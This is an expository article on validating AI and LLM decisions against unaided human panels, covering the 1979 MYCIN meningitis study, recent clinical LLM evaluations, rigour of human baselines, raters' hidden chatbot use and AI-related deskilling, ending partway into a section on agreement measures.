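# Using human decision makers as benchmarks for validating model decisions

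## Testing a model against people on the same cases

One way to check a computer model's decisions is to give the same cases to people who do not use the model and compare their decisions with its own. The procedure is much the same whether the model is a list of hand-written rules, a statistical classifier or a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) traces its use in medicine to 1959, when Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted proposed complex written cases as the test for diagnostic computers. For decades, programs did so badly on such cases that researchers could reasonably leave doctors out of the comparison. Once LLMs began to score near the top, researchers could no longer tell from the score alone whether a model decided as well as a doctor would, so they needed to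 test doctors on the same cases.

Comparing a model with people is most useful when nobody can look up the right answer. A program that recommends treatment often needs a human benchmark, unlike one that adds numbers, because competent doctors choose different treatments and a patient's recovery or death is only limited evidence of whether the choice was right.

A *shared test case* is a case that the model and the people receive with the same information. An *unaided decision maker* decides the case without seeing the output of the model under test or of any other AI tool. A *human panel* is a group of unaided decision makers whose decisions form the benchmark. A *rater* is anyone who assigns a label, score or verdict to a case.

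By 1979, tests of a program called MYCIN had already shown much of what can go right or wrong with the method. Researchers at Stanford University began work on MYCIN in 1972. It advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections, at first bacteremia (bacteria in the blood) and later meningitis (inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord). It applied rules that the team drew from specialists' experience, published cases and hospital records. The team evaluated its advice three times.

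### Two trials without a yardstick

Edward Shortliffe ran the first trial of MYCIN for his 1974 doctoral dissertation. Five faculty members and fellows from Stanford's infectious disease division each ran one bacteremia case through the program to become familiar with it, then read printouts of its questions and advice for 14 more. Their approval rate was just under 75%. For the second trial, in the mid-1970s, the team recruited ten specialists, half of them from outside Stanford, and gave them copies of 15 patients' charts up to the moment of the treatment decision. The specialists received a small fee, but some took more than a year to return the forms. Although the team had refined the program considerably since the first trial, the approval rate was again about 75%.

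In *The Problem of Evaluation*, the MYCIN team later admitted that they had learned little from this number. They had wanted a majority of experts to approve the advice in at least 90% of cases before offering the program for clinical use, and 75% looked poor for a program meant to perform like an expert. But neither trial had reviewers rate a human specialist's advice on the same cases, so the team couldn't tell how the program compared with specialists. At 75%, it would be well short of them if they approve of one another's advice 95% of the time, but ahead if they approve of it only 60% of the time.

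The reviewers also knew that they were judging a computer. One doubted that the machine had "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is", since one would have to see such a patient to judge. That may be a fair point about medicine, but it counts against the program whatever drug it recommends. The team came to suspect that the reviewers were holding MYCIN to a stricter standard than they would apply to a human consultant. The team inferred this from the reviewers' comments and could not measure it without human advice to compare with the program's. Critics also objected that Stanford doctors had judged a Stanford program in the first trial. Prescribing habits and bacterial resistance vary by region, so doctors elsewhere might not have approved of the program's advice.

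### The blinded study of 1979

For the third evaluation, the team added human competitors and hid every competitor's identity, including MYCIN's. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes the design in enough detail to copy, and the study is still a good template.

A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its knowledge of meningitis chose ten hard-to-diagnose patients from the charts of a county hospital affiliated with Stanford. No more than three cases could be viral, and there had to be at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. For each patient, the team wrote a detailed summary covering the history, physical examination, laboratory data, and course of the illness in hospital up to the start of treatment. The task was to choose drugs before the laboratory had identified the organism, when a doctor has to allow for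 several possible organisms at once.

MYCIN worked only from these summaries, and the team made no changes to the program. The team gave the same summaries to eight people at Stanford who had no connection with the project: five faculty specialists in infectious diseases, a postdoctoral fellow in the same field, a senior resident and a senior medical student. They could consult textbooks and take as long as they liked. Together with MYCIN's prescription and these eight, the treatment the patient had actually received at the county hospital made ten prescriptions for each case.

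Eight infectious disease specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on the management of meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. For each case, they received a summary and the ten prescriptions, in random order and a uniform format. They did not know who had written which prescription, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. They were to write down their own recommendation first, then classify each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The eight specialists each rated ten prescriptions for ten cases, giving 800 ratings. Yu and colleagues counted the first two classes as "acceptable".

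| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, of 80 | Cases approved by at least five of the eight raters, of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treating doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
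| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first with 65%. The five faculty specialists ranged from 42.5% to 62.5% and averaged 55.5%, and the student came last with 30%. The student's low score makes MYCIN's result more credible, because a high score would mean nothing if students scored as well as professors.

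Although MYCIN came first, the study supports only placing it among the Stanford specialists, not ranking it above them. The differences among the prescribers were larger than chance would readily produce (p < 0.01), but that result covers all ten together, including the student. MYCIN led the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, which is less than the inconsistency in the ratings. Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, rechecked the data and found 15 ratings in which a specialist rejected a prescription identical to his own, and 22 in which a specialist gave different marks to identical treatments for the same patient. These 37 contradictions in 800 ratings average nearly four for each prescriber's 80. They probably arose because the forms also showed doses, which the specialists were told to ignore but sometimes didn't.

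Letsinger's check tested *reliability*, the degree to which repeated or independent ratings of the same case agree. A specialist who accepts penicillin for a patient on one line of the form and rejects it for the same patient three lines down is rating unreliably. *Validity* is the degree to which decisions or scores track what they are meant to track. The specialists' ratings are valid if the prescriptions they accept are the ones that would treat the patient well. Ratings can be reliable without being valid, as when eight specialists who all learned from the same outdated textbook agree on the wrong prescription.

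Partly for this reason, Yu and colleagues also checked whether the prescribed drugs would have worked against the organism the laboratory eventually found, a criterion that did not depend on the raters' opinions. MYCIN, the treating doctors and three of the faculty specialists covered every treatable pathogen. The other five prescribers failed to cover one a total of seven times.

Five of the seven failures involved a single patient with tuberculous meningitis. Each prescriber wrote one prescription per patient, so all five prescribers with any failure missed that case. The other two failures were both the student's. Without that patient, no physician would have had a failure, so the difference between the specialists on this criterion comes from one case.

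It also rewards overprescribing. The treating doctors missed no pathogens, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight a single drug or none would have been enough. Extra drugs bring side effects and a risk of further infection. The two criteria also ranked people differently. For example, the lowest-rated faculty specialist covered every pathogen, while the highest-rated one missed the tuberculosis.

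*The Problem of Evaluation* explains why the team judged MYCIN against expert opinion rather than laboratory results. The team did not want to call a recommendation wrong if it covered the four most likely bacteria and the culture then grew a fifth, so rare that no expert had thought of it. Survival is no better as a standard, since some patients die on the best available treatment and others recover on the wrong one. The team therefore counted MYCIN as "correct" when its recommendations matched those of experts who had the same information, even if both turned out to be mistaken. The choice is defensible, but this standard cannot detect an error that all the experts share.

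The study's main limitation, which Yu and colleagues acknowledged, is that it used only ten cases. The eight specialists were busy and already had 100 prescriptions each to rate, so they could not have taken on many more cases. All ten patients came from one hospital, and the researchers deliberately favoured hard cases because a random sample might have covered too narrow a range of meningitis to be a useful test. In six of the ten cases, microscopy of the spinal fluid showed no organisms, so the prescribers had only clinical signs to go on. Yu and colleagues expected more consensus on routine cases. If so, neither MYCIN's 65% nor the faculty's 55.5% is a good guide to performance on ordinary admissions.

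The comparison has two other, less obvious limits. The treating doctors had examined their patients while everyone else read a summary, so their prescriptions were not based on strictly the same information. MYCIN's rules also came from specialists much like the raters, so some of the agreement between the program and the raters may reflect shared training.

### The three roles of human decisions

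This study used human decisions in three ways. The outside specialists' verdicts, acceptable or not, served as the *reference label*, the answer a study scores decisions against. A reference label can also come from a rule or from a later event, as with the organism that grew in the laboratory.

The Stanford prescribers and the treating doctors were *comparators*, people or panels that a study scores against the same reference label as the model so that a reader can compare the scores. The bacteremia trials had none. In the meningitis study, a majority of raters approved MYCIN's choice in 70% of cases and the average faculty member's in 44%. The team concluded in retrospect that MYCIN's 75% in the bacteremia trials had been better than Stanford faculty could generally have managed. That is probably right, though it applies a result about meningitis to a different disease, with different patients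 and raters.

The third job was to measure how much agreement is attainable, using the specialists' agreement with one another. Letsinger calculated how often each possible pair of the eight gave the same verdict, acceptable or not, on the same prescription. The average was 59.1%. For 53 of the 100 prescriptions, the specialists did not reach a two-thirds majority either way. In one case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, and so did four of the eight. The other four marked that choice unacceptable because they wanted chloramphenicol as well until the laboratory had identified the organism, so no prescription could have satisfied all eight. The original target of 90% had assumed more consensus than these specialists had.

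Much of the trouble in later studies comes from letting one of these jobs stand in for another. The plainest instance is to compute agreement with experts and read it against 100%. The review *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, published in February 2026, puts the average agreement between LLMs and infectious disease specialists on antibiotic decisions at about 50% across 12 studies. That sounds mediocre. Whether it is depends on how often two specialists would have agreed on the same cases, and 59.1% from 1979 is a warning about what the answer might be. (It cannot serve as the answer, because the MYCIN raters were passing verdicts on other people's prescriptions, which is an easier thing to agree on than the choice of a drug.)

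Another mistake is to treat the decisions of the people being compared with the model as the correct answers. A model scored by how often it matches hospital records gets credit for repeating the treating doctors' errors. In the MYCIN study, outside specialists rejected the treating doctors' prescriptions in 34 of 80 ratings. A program that copied those prescriptions exactly would have scored 100% against the records but 57.5% with the specialists, and would have prescribed the same unnecessary drugs.

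Raters can also serve as comparators. Letsinger tried this deliberately, matching each specialist's own recommendation to one of the ten prescriptions where he could and letting the other seven specialists judge it. The specialists averaged 69.9%, and half of them outscored every prescriber in the study, including MYCIN. It seems doubtful that the outside specialists simply knew more than the Stanford faculty, since three of the five faculty members would have qualified for the outside group. The team suspected the forms. Specialists were supposed to write down a recommendation before turning the page to the ten prescriptions, but nothing prevented them from looking ahead, and seeing the prescriptions would have helped considerably. Later studies tend to use different people as raters and comparators. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026),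 a test of the diagnostic system Doctorina, eight physicians worked through the cases in one supervised session in Warsaw, and other physicians evaluated the outputs.

A study can assign the roles properly and still have the weakness of the earliest MYCIN trials. *Evaluating chain-of-thought prompting in a GPT chatbot for BCID2 interpretation and stewardship* (Tassone, Hitchcock and colleagues, 2025) compared a GPT-4 chatbot with a hospital's own antibiotic advisory team, the comparator, on 43 cases of bacteremia. Infectious disease physicians from the same hospital supplied the reference label by reviewing each record and forming their own view. The raters found harmful or inadequate advice in 13% of the chatbot's evaluations and 4% of the team's.

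The raters, however, had printouts of their colleagues' note and the chatbot's responses, and the study describes no attempt to disguise which was which. This raises the familiar concern that people hold computers to a stricter standard. The chatbot also lacked some information the doctors had, such as how many of a patient's blood samples had tested positive, which helps distinguish a real infection from a contaminated sample. Some of its errors, such as wrong doses for patients with impaired kidneys, were concrete enough that blinding would hardly have changed how they were rated. It is unclear how much of the gap between 13% and 4% would have remained in a fairer test.

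### Comparing decisions directly or judging them blind

Researchers can compare a model's decisions with people's in two basic ways. In a *direct comparison*, they count how often the model's answers match the people's, or how often each side's answers match a known correct answer. In a *blind comparison*, a third party judges the decisions without knowing whether a person or a model made each one.

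Testing a model and people on the same cases suits questions with one right answer. In *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025), nine clinicians, three each of junior, intermediate and senior rank, diagnosed 110 patients with 12 rare diseases among them. The clinicians worked only from standardized health records, without reference books or other tools, and the model received the same records. Since each patient had one of a known set of diseases, the researchers could score the clinicians and the model without asking for anyone's opinion.

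Counting matches can mislead when several answers are acceptable. Two doctors who prescribe nafcillin and oxacillin for the same patient have made practically the same decision, and the MYCIN raters treated the two drugs as equivalent in one case, but a simple count of matches would record a disagreement. A blind judge can recognize that two different prescriptions are equally good, and cannot favour the human one. Yu and colleagues recommended their design for decisions with "no clear right or wrong choice".

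Blind judging takes a great deal of expert time, is only as reliable as the judges, and works only if they can't tell which answers came from the model. Brodeur and colleagues used it in an experiment with 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. Two senior physicians and two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o (both since superseded), listed possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's stay. Two other senior physicians scored the lists without knowing their source. At the first point, when the patient had just arrived and little information was available, o1 named the exact or a very close diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, against 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. By admission to a ward or intensive care, the gaps had narrowed, with o1 at 81.6% and the physicians at 78.9% and 69.7%.

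Brodeur and colleagues also tested whether the blinding worked, which the MYCIN team had not reported doing. They asked both raters to guess whether each list came from a human or an AI. One answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and the other for 94.4%, and Brodeur and colleagues judged the blinding successful. It mostly was, but the first rater identified the source correctly for 15.2%. If both percentages refer to all the lists, nearly all of that rater's guesses were right, so some lists evidently contained clues to their source.

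The two raters gave the same quality score to only 54% of the lists, on a scale with more steps than the acceptable-or-not rating used for MYCIN. A blind comparison also covers only the task that the judges saw. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, made this point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. The press release referred to emergency room decisions, but the physicians and models had given second opinions on diagnosis and had not managed patients in real time.

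Researchers can also use the two designs in sequence. In *Comparison of OneChoice AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Recommendations with Infectious Disease Specialists*, Gómez de la Torre, Frenkel and colleagues (2026) first asked 194 physicians in Lima to choose antibiotics for real cases of urinary tract infection, and compared their choices with those of OneChoice, a commercial program. They counted a match only if the drug, dose, interval and duration were all the same. The physicians' first choice matched the program's in 50.9% of evaluations. The rate was 65.7% for infectious disease specialists and 44.2% for other physicians.

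The program matched specialists more often, which suggests that it was often right where a non-specialist differed from it, but match rates alone can't establish that. The researchers therefore sent the disagreements to an outside panel that was not told which recommendations were the program's. The panel preferred the program's recommendation in more than 90% of these cases. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes OneChoice, which is a reason to want the result repeated by others. Still, the match rate and the panel's result together are far more informative than the match rate alone, which a reader might have taken to mean that the program was wrong half the time. Sending only the disagreements to the panel also saves expert time, but it misses cases where the program and the physician make the same mistake, because those count as matches.

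## Who can serve as the human benchmark

Whether a model matches "human performance" depends on which humans the researchers test and under what conditions. In the 1979 MYCIN study, the human prescribers' approval ratings ranged from 30% to 62.5%, so a program that scored 50% would have scored higher than the student and the resident but lower than four of the five faculty specialists. Researchers usually call the human panel's score a *human baseline*, and they often publish it with little detail about the people on the panel.

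### What a fair panel requires

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, used measurement theory and earlier writing about AI evaluation to build a framework for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines. They turned it into a checklist and applied it to 115 baselines for foundation models (large general-purpose models, including LLMs). They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models reliably, which weakens many claims that a model is "super-human".

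Basic facts about human testing are often missing in the narrower field of visual question answering, where a model answers questions about an image. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, audited 101 papers that introduced tests of this kind. Fifty-two report no human baseline, and another 28 don't give the number of participants in their human evaluation. Only one mentions a time limit, and only one gives the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the original experimenters may have been careful, but a reader has no way to check.

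Kang and colleagues then measured how much such details matter. They gave 960 questions from ten of these tests to paid volunteers under four conditions. Participants saw the image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and they read the question either only after the image or both before and after it. Accuracy was 66.9% when people saw the image briefly and read the question only afterward, and 81.0% when they read the question first and had unlimited time with the image. On one test the gap reached 24 points. Of 20 models, 13 outperformed people in the first of these conditions, but only six outperformed people in the second.

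It is unfair to compare a person who only glimpses an image with a model that has the whole image, and Kang and colleagues recommend the most generous of their four conditions as the standard. Even under that condition, the person may have less information than the model. One of the ten tests, V\*, asks about small details in large images. Participants with unlimited time scored only 60.6% on it, when guessing would have given 50%, while the published human score is 98.95%. The participants saw a fixed-size picture and could not zoom in, which may explain much of the difference, but the two scores also come from different sets of questions and different answer formats.

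The panel also has to consist of the kind of people the claim is about. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a test of how models behave in games where the players' interests partly conflict, takes its human baseline from 50 workers on a Chinese crowdsourcing platform. Each worker plays all 24 games with the same interface and payoffs as the models, so the tasks match well. But the workers are a convenience sample (people who happened to be available and met the entry rules), and the paper does not present the workers' choices as an estimate of the wider population's social preferences. A model that cooperates more than these workers may not cooperate more than people in general.

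Crowd workers are a good benchmark for jobs that crowd workers do, such as labelling social media posts. Calling them "humans" is misleading when the task needs training or the answer varies with culture, and even more so when the panel is tiny. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) criticised a claim that a program classified images better than people do, because the study behind it had tested one person. A single score doesn't show how much people vary, and that person might have been unusually good, unusually bad or tired.

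Cowley and colleagues recommend that researchers give the humans and the model the same or closely matched cases, and allow for human limits such as fatigue and memory unless they are studying those limits. They also recommend following ordinary practices of experimental psychology, such as running a pilot study to check that participants understand the task and that the pay is fair, giving each participant the cases in a different order, and reporting how much participants differed. Members of the research team should not sit on the panel.

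People who are paid the same whatever they answer have little reason to think hard. Of the 88 papers in *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of experiments on people deciding with AI help, that describe the parts of their payment scheme, 47 mention both a base payment and a bonus. Experimenters most often judge performance by accuracy. Paying for accuracy encourages effort, but it also gives participants a reason to look for help the experimenters have forbidden.

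Much of this takes little effort to report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of AI models, calls for a developer to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how it recruited them, what resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the model's. A developer with no human baseline has to explain why.

### Doctors without their reference books

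The Microsoft study *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard these requirements are to apply. It turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which a doctor or a model starts with two or three sentences about the patient, asks questions, orders tests and then commits to a diagnosis. Twenty-one doctors with a median of 12 years' experience attempted the 56 most recent cases, completing about 36 each, and got 19.9% right on average. The team's own system, which runs on OpenAI's o3 model, got about 80% right across all 304.

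The doctors and the system received the same opening text and put their questions to the same program, so the comparison was fair in what each could learn about the case. But the doctors could not use search engines, language models or other online medical sources. Nori and colleagues had good reasons for the ban. The journal's cases are online, so a doctor could have found the published answer. Some search engines also show AI-written summaries, which would have made the exercise partly a test of another model. However, the researchers concede that doctors do not normally work without these resources.

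*Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) suggests that the ban may not have held the doctors back much. In that study, raters scored clinicians' lists of possible diagnoses for appropriateness. The lists averaged 3.74 when clinicians had no help, 3.80 when they could search, and 4.06 when they could use a language model. The model alone scored 4.34. The exercise was different, and a search engine is no substitute for a colleague, but reference tools alone seem unlikely to close a gap of 60 percentage points.

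Another option is to allow ordinary tools and forbid only AI, which is closer to normal practice. In the randomized trial *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026), the control doctors could use the internet but were told not to use any language model. The cases came from a Beijing hospital's own records, which made it much harder to look up a published solution. But even a doctor who follows the instruction may read an AI-written summary at the top of the search results.

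Expertise is the weaker part of the Microsoft comparison. All 21 doctors were generalists, but the cases came from all of medicine, and in practice a generalist would refer many of these patients to a specialist. The doctors also worked alone, while the system simulated a panel of five doctors with different roles. Nori and colleagues ask whether the system should be compared with one doctor or a hospital's whole team, and the answer depends on the claim being tested. A lone generalist is a sensible benchmark for a tool meant for remote clinics, where patients would otherwise see one, but a poor benchmark for the claim that a system diagnoses better than medicine as a whole can.

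The benchmark can also be either the average performer or the best one. The best of the 21 doctors got 41% right, twice the average. Some of that lead was probably luck. If all the doctors had been equally skilled and had each diagnosed 36 cases, the top score would still have been about a third by chance. A fair test against the best doctor would use one set of cases to pick that doctor and a fresh set for the comparison. The average is the better guide to what a patient can expect from whichever doctor is on duty, while the best score gives some idea of what an unaided person can achieve.

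### Why the panel must be unaided

If people see a model's answer before giving their own, their agreement with it partly measures how persuasive the answer is. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this effect with 410 online workers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* In the main task, workers read excerpts from community conversations about vaccination in New York and marked which of 20 themes each excerpt contained. Five workers labelled each of the 200 excerpts, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some workers had no help, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as a line of text, as a line that named AI as the source, or already highlighted on the form.

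The workers' majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% without suggestions and by 81% to 87% with them. Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against each set of majority labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from workers who had seen its text suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same in both calculations, so all of the improvement came from the change in the reference labels.

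The suggestions also changed the findings about the conversations. Unaided workers found only four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19. GPT-4 may have correctly identified excerpts that the unaided workers missed, but the assisted labels can't show whether it did, because they are no longer independent of the model being tested.

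Schroeder and colleagues caution that their task was deliberately ambiguous and that specialists might resist suggestions better than crowd workers. Expertise gives only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms while seeing suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong. On those cases, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Real systems err far less often and nobody's health depended on the answers, so these figures don't indicate how large the effect would be in a clinic, but they do show that hiring experts is not enough to keep a panel independent.

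Researchers who want to study AI assistance can still get an unaided answer by asking for it first. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each. The physicians recorded their own answer, then saw the answer and citations of an AI system called CORA and could change theirs. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Comparing the answers before and after shows that physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones. When CORA was wrong, physicians who had initially been right kept their answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought a citation supported CORA's answer, and in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none did.

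Only the physicians' first answers, given before they saw CORA's answer to the same question, could serve as a benchmark, and even those may have been affected by CORA's earlier answers. By the tenth question, a physician had seen nine of them and might have reasoned differently or tried less hard on the first attempt. A separate group that never sees the system avoids this problem. The study also needs to enforce the order, or participants can look ahead, as the MYCIN specialists could.

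### Raters who use AI in secret

Researchers choose what to show a panel, but they have less control over what else its members consult. An online worker can paste a question into a chatbot and submit an answer that looks exactly like a human decision. Bonuses for accuracy reward this, and workers have reason to hide it, so researchers can't easily tell how common it is. If many workers do it, a study meant to compare a model with people partly compares it with chatbots. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Meta's Llama agreed with each other more closely than either agreed with unaided workers, so chatbot use could make a model look closer to human judgment than it is, even if the workers consulted a different model.

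The usual checks on data quality help only a little. *M3-BENCH* uses the platform's fraud signals and response times to find people with more than one account. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends monitoring a running study for suspiciously fast completions, identical responses, the same option chosen throughout, and duplicate IP addresses. Cowley and colleagues suggest attention checks and easy questions with known answers. These methods are good at catching careless workers, but a chatbot can pass an attention check, and a worker who cheats can wait a plausible time before submitting. In the vaccination study, the suggestions changed workers' labels enormously, but workers failed basic comprehension questions about as often with suggestions as without.

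An unexplained rise in agreement may be a better warning. When Schroeder and colleagues counted only the labels that all five workers chose, the overlap with GPT-4's labels was 8% without suggestions and between 28% and 38% with them. A researcher who saw raters converge like this might think their work was reliable. Clearer instructions can also raise agreement, so convergence alone doesn't prove that anyone cheated, but it is a reason to repeat part of the task under supervision.

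Supervision is the most dependable safeguard, as in the Doctorina study's single session in Warsaw. Because it is expensive, one compromise is to supervise a small group and compare it with a larger online one. Kang and colleagues tested 100 people online and 20 in person, using a chin rest and a gaze-tracking webcam for the in-person group. They wanted to control what participants saw, but the same design would also show whether an online group does suspiciously better than people in a room.

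Professionals are hard to use as an unaided benchmark because AI is already part of their work. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 66% for the share of American physicians who use language models. The paper's own trial gave 101 generalist physicians six cases each: two with conventional resources and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. When the researchers regrouped the answers by actual AI use, they relied on chat records and physicians' own reports, and counted every answer from the conventional arm as unaided. Any secret AI use in that arm would probably have improved the "unaided" score and made AI assistance look less helpful than it was. The 2026 guidelines recommend asking participants about their earlier use of AI before assigning them to groups. This lets researchers compare heavy users with people who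 rarely use the tools, though it doesn't make anyone unaided.

### Whether unaided skill survives

Past work with AI can change how a person performs, even if they follow every rule. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of AI help, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. It is uncertain whether experienced professionals react similarly, but such an effect could distort the unaided results of any study in which the same people work first with AI and then without it, as some of Wu and colleagues' physicians did. That trial varied the order, which spreads the effect across the conditions but does not remove it.

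The best-known evidence on professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps in late 2021. After that, the exam date determined whether a colonoscopy used the tool. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, 795 in the three months before the tool arrived and 648 in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies in their careers. The share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, with a 95% confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 points. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes the study in detail.

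Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, raises several objections. The study was observational, and it is unclear whether patients were randomly assigned to go without AI in the later period. The researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The two groups of patients also differed, though one difference makes the result harder to dismiss. The later group had more men, and men in this study were more likely to have adenomas, so that difference alone should have raised detection.

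A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

| Doctors | What counted as a detection | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
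|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | Any adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | Not part of the comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | Any polyp of at least 5 mm | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | Any polyp of at least 5 mm | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors seem to have kept part of their gain, but that part almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor performed each examination. Three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and all three had started with below-average detection rates, so the detection rate for that phase is weighted towards doctors who found more polyps from the start.

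The Norwegian trial has the stronger design, since it followed the same doctors for longer and planned the comparison in advance, but it does not refute the Polish result. Its confidence interval for experienced doctors still includes a fall of about five points. Those doctors also found no more polyps with the tool than without it, so perhaps they never came to depend on it. The trial's measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm. A loss of vigilance may show up there, because AI helped doctors mainly with small adenomas in a trial that Sánchez reviews. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another colonoscopy study, interprets that study's results as reassuring. Loss of unaided skill is a plausible risk, but the evidence so far is mixed.

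Some doctors dispute that a fall in unaided detection would amount to harm. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, prefer to call it "skill reallocation". Once a tool reliably spots polyps, a doctor can give more attention to exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let the skills needed when the tool fails or gives misleading results deteriorate. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. Hospitals that did this would also keep a supply of doctors fit to serve on an unaided panel, and a record of how their skill was changing.

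### When people will work with the model

If a model will advise people, it may be better to test how well they decide with its help than whether it beats a person working alone. Beating a person shows that the model could replace them, but a hospital that plans to keep its nurses needs to know how well they decide when they use the model, and separate scores for each can't show that. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so comparing it with unaided doctors would have suggested a much larger benefit.

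AI assistance can also make human performance worse. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), researchers describe their test of an AI warning tool for intensive care. 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past cases and rated their concern for the patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with a predicted chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with notes highlighting relevant data, or with both. Good performance meant high concern for the real emergencies and low concern for the rest.

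Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A fall of more than 100% implies that participants were more worried about non-emergency patients than about emergency patients. Testing the nurses and the algorithm separately had suggested that they would complement each other, because nurses without AI easily handled cases that the algorithm struggled with. But once nurses saw the algorithm's misleading predictions, they got those cases wrong too. Nearly all the participants were students. The figures describe the tool at its best and worst, so its net effect on a ward would depend on how often its predictions are misleading.

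Testing people and models together is slow and expensive, and the result depends on how skilled the participants are with the tool. In Wu and colleagues' trial, AI assistance improved the physicians' management plans, but some physicians who had access to AI never used it, and those who did often left out its good recommendations. The assisted physicians still scored below leading models working alone. A different interface or another year of practice might change that, and the researchers would then have to repeat the trial. Testing the model alone is still a cheap way to screen out weak models, and it is essential for systems that will act without a person.

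A test of people with AI still needs an unaided group. The nursing researchers could not have said that misleading predictions did harm without knowing how well participants did with no tool. The unaided group also shows what will happen when the system is down and which cases people already handle well. In those cases, a tool has little to add and a bad suggestion can do the most damage.

The unaided group can distort the result if exposure to AI has already changed its members' skills. In reply to letters about their study, including the one from van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń and colleagues noted that control groups in randomized trials may have lost some skill this way. If so, those trials overstate how much AI helps, because they compare it with doctors whose skills have declined. Hospitals that already use a tool can have staff handle some real cases without it, but this measures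 only their current skill. To measure how the tool changes that skill, hospitals need to test staff before introducing it, as Pedersen and colleagues did, because they can't collect that baseline afterwards.

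## Measuring agreement between people and models

The simplest measure of agreement is *raw agreement*, the share of cases on which two raters, or a rater and a model, give the same answer. The 59.1% figure for the MYCIN specialists is an example. Raw agreement is easy to calculate and explain, but it can be high even when raters haven't read the cases, because two people who say yes to almost everything will agree on almost everything.

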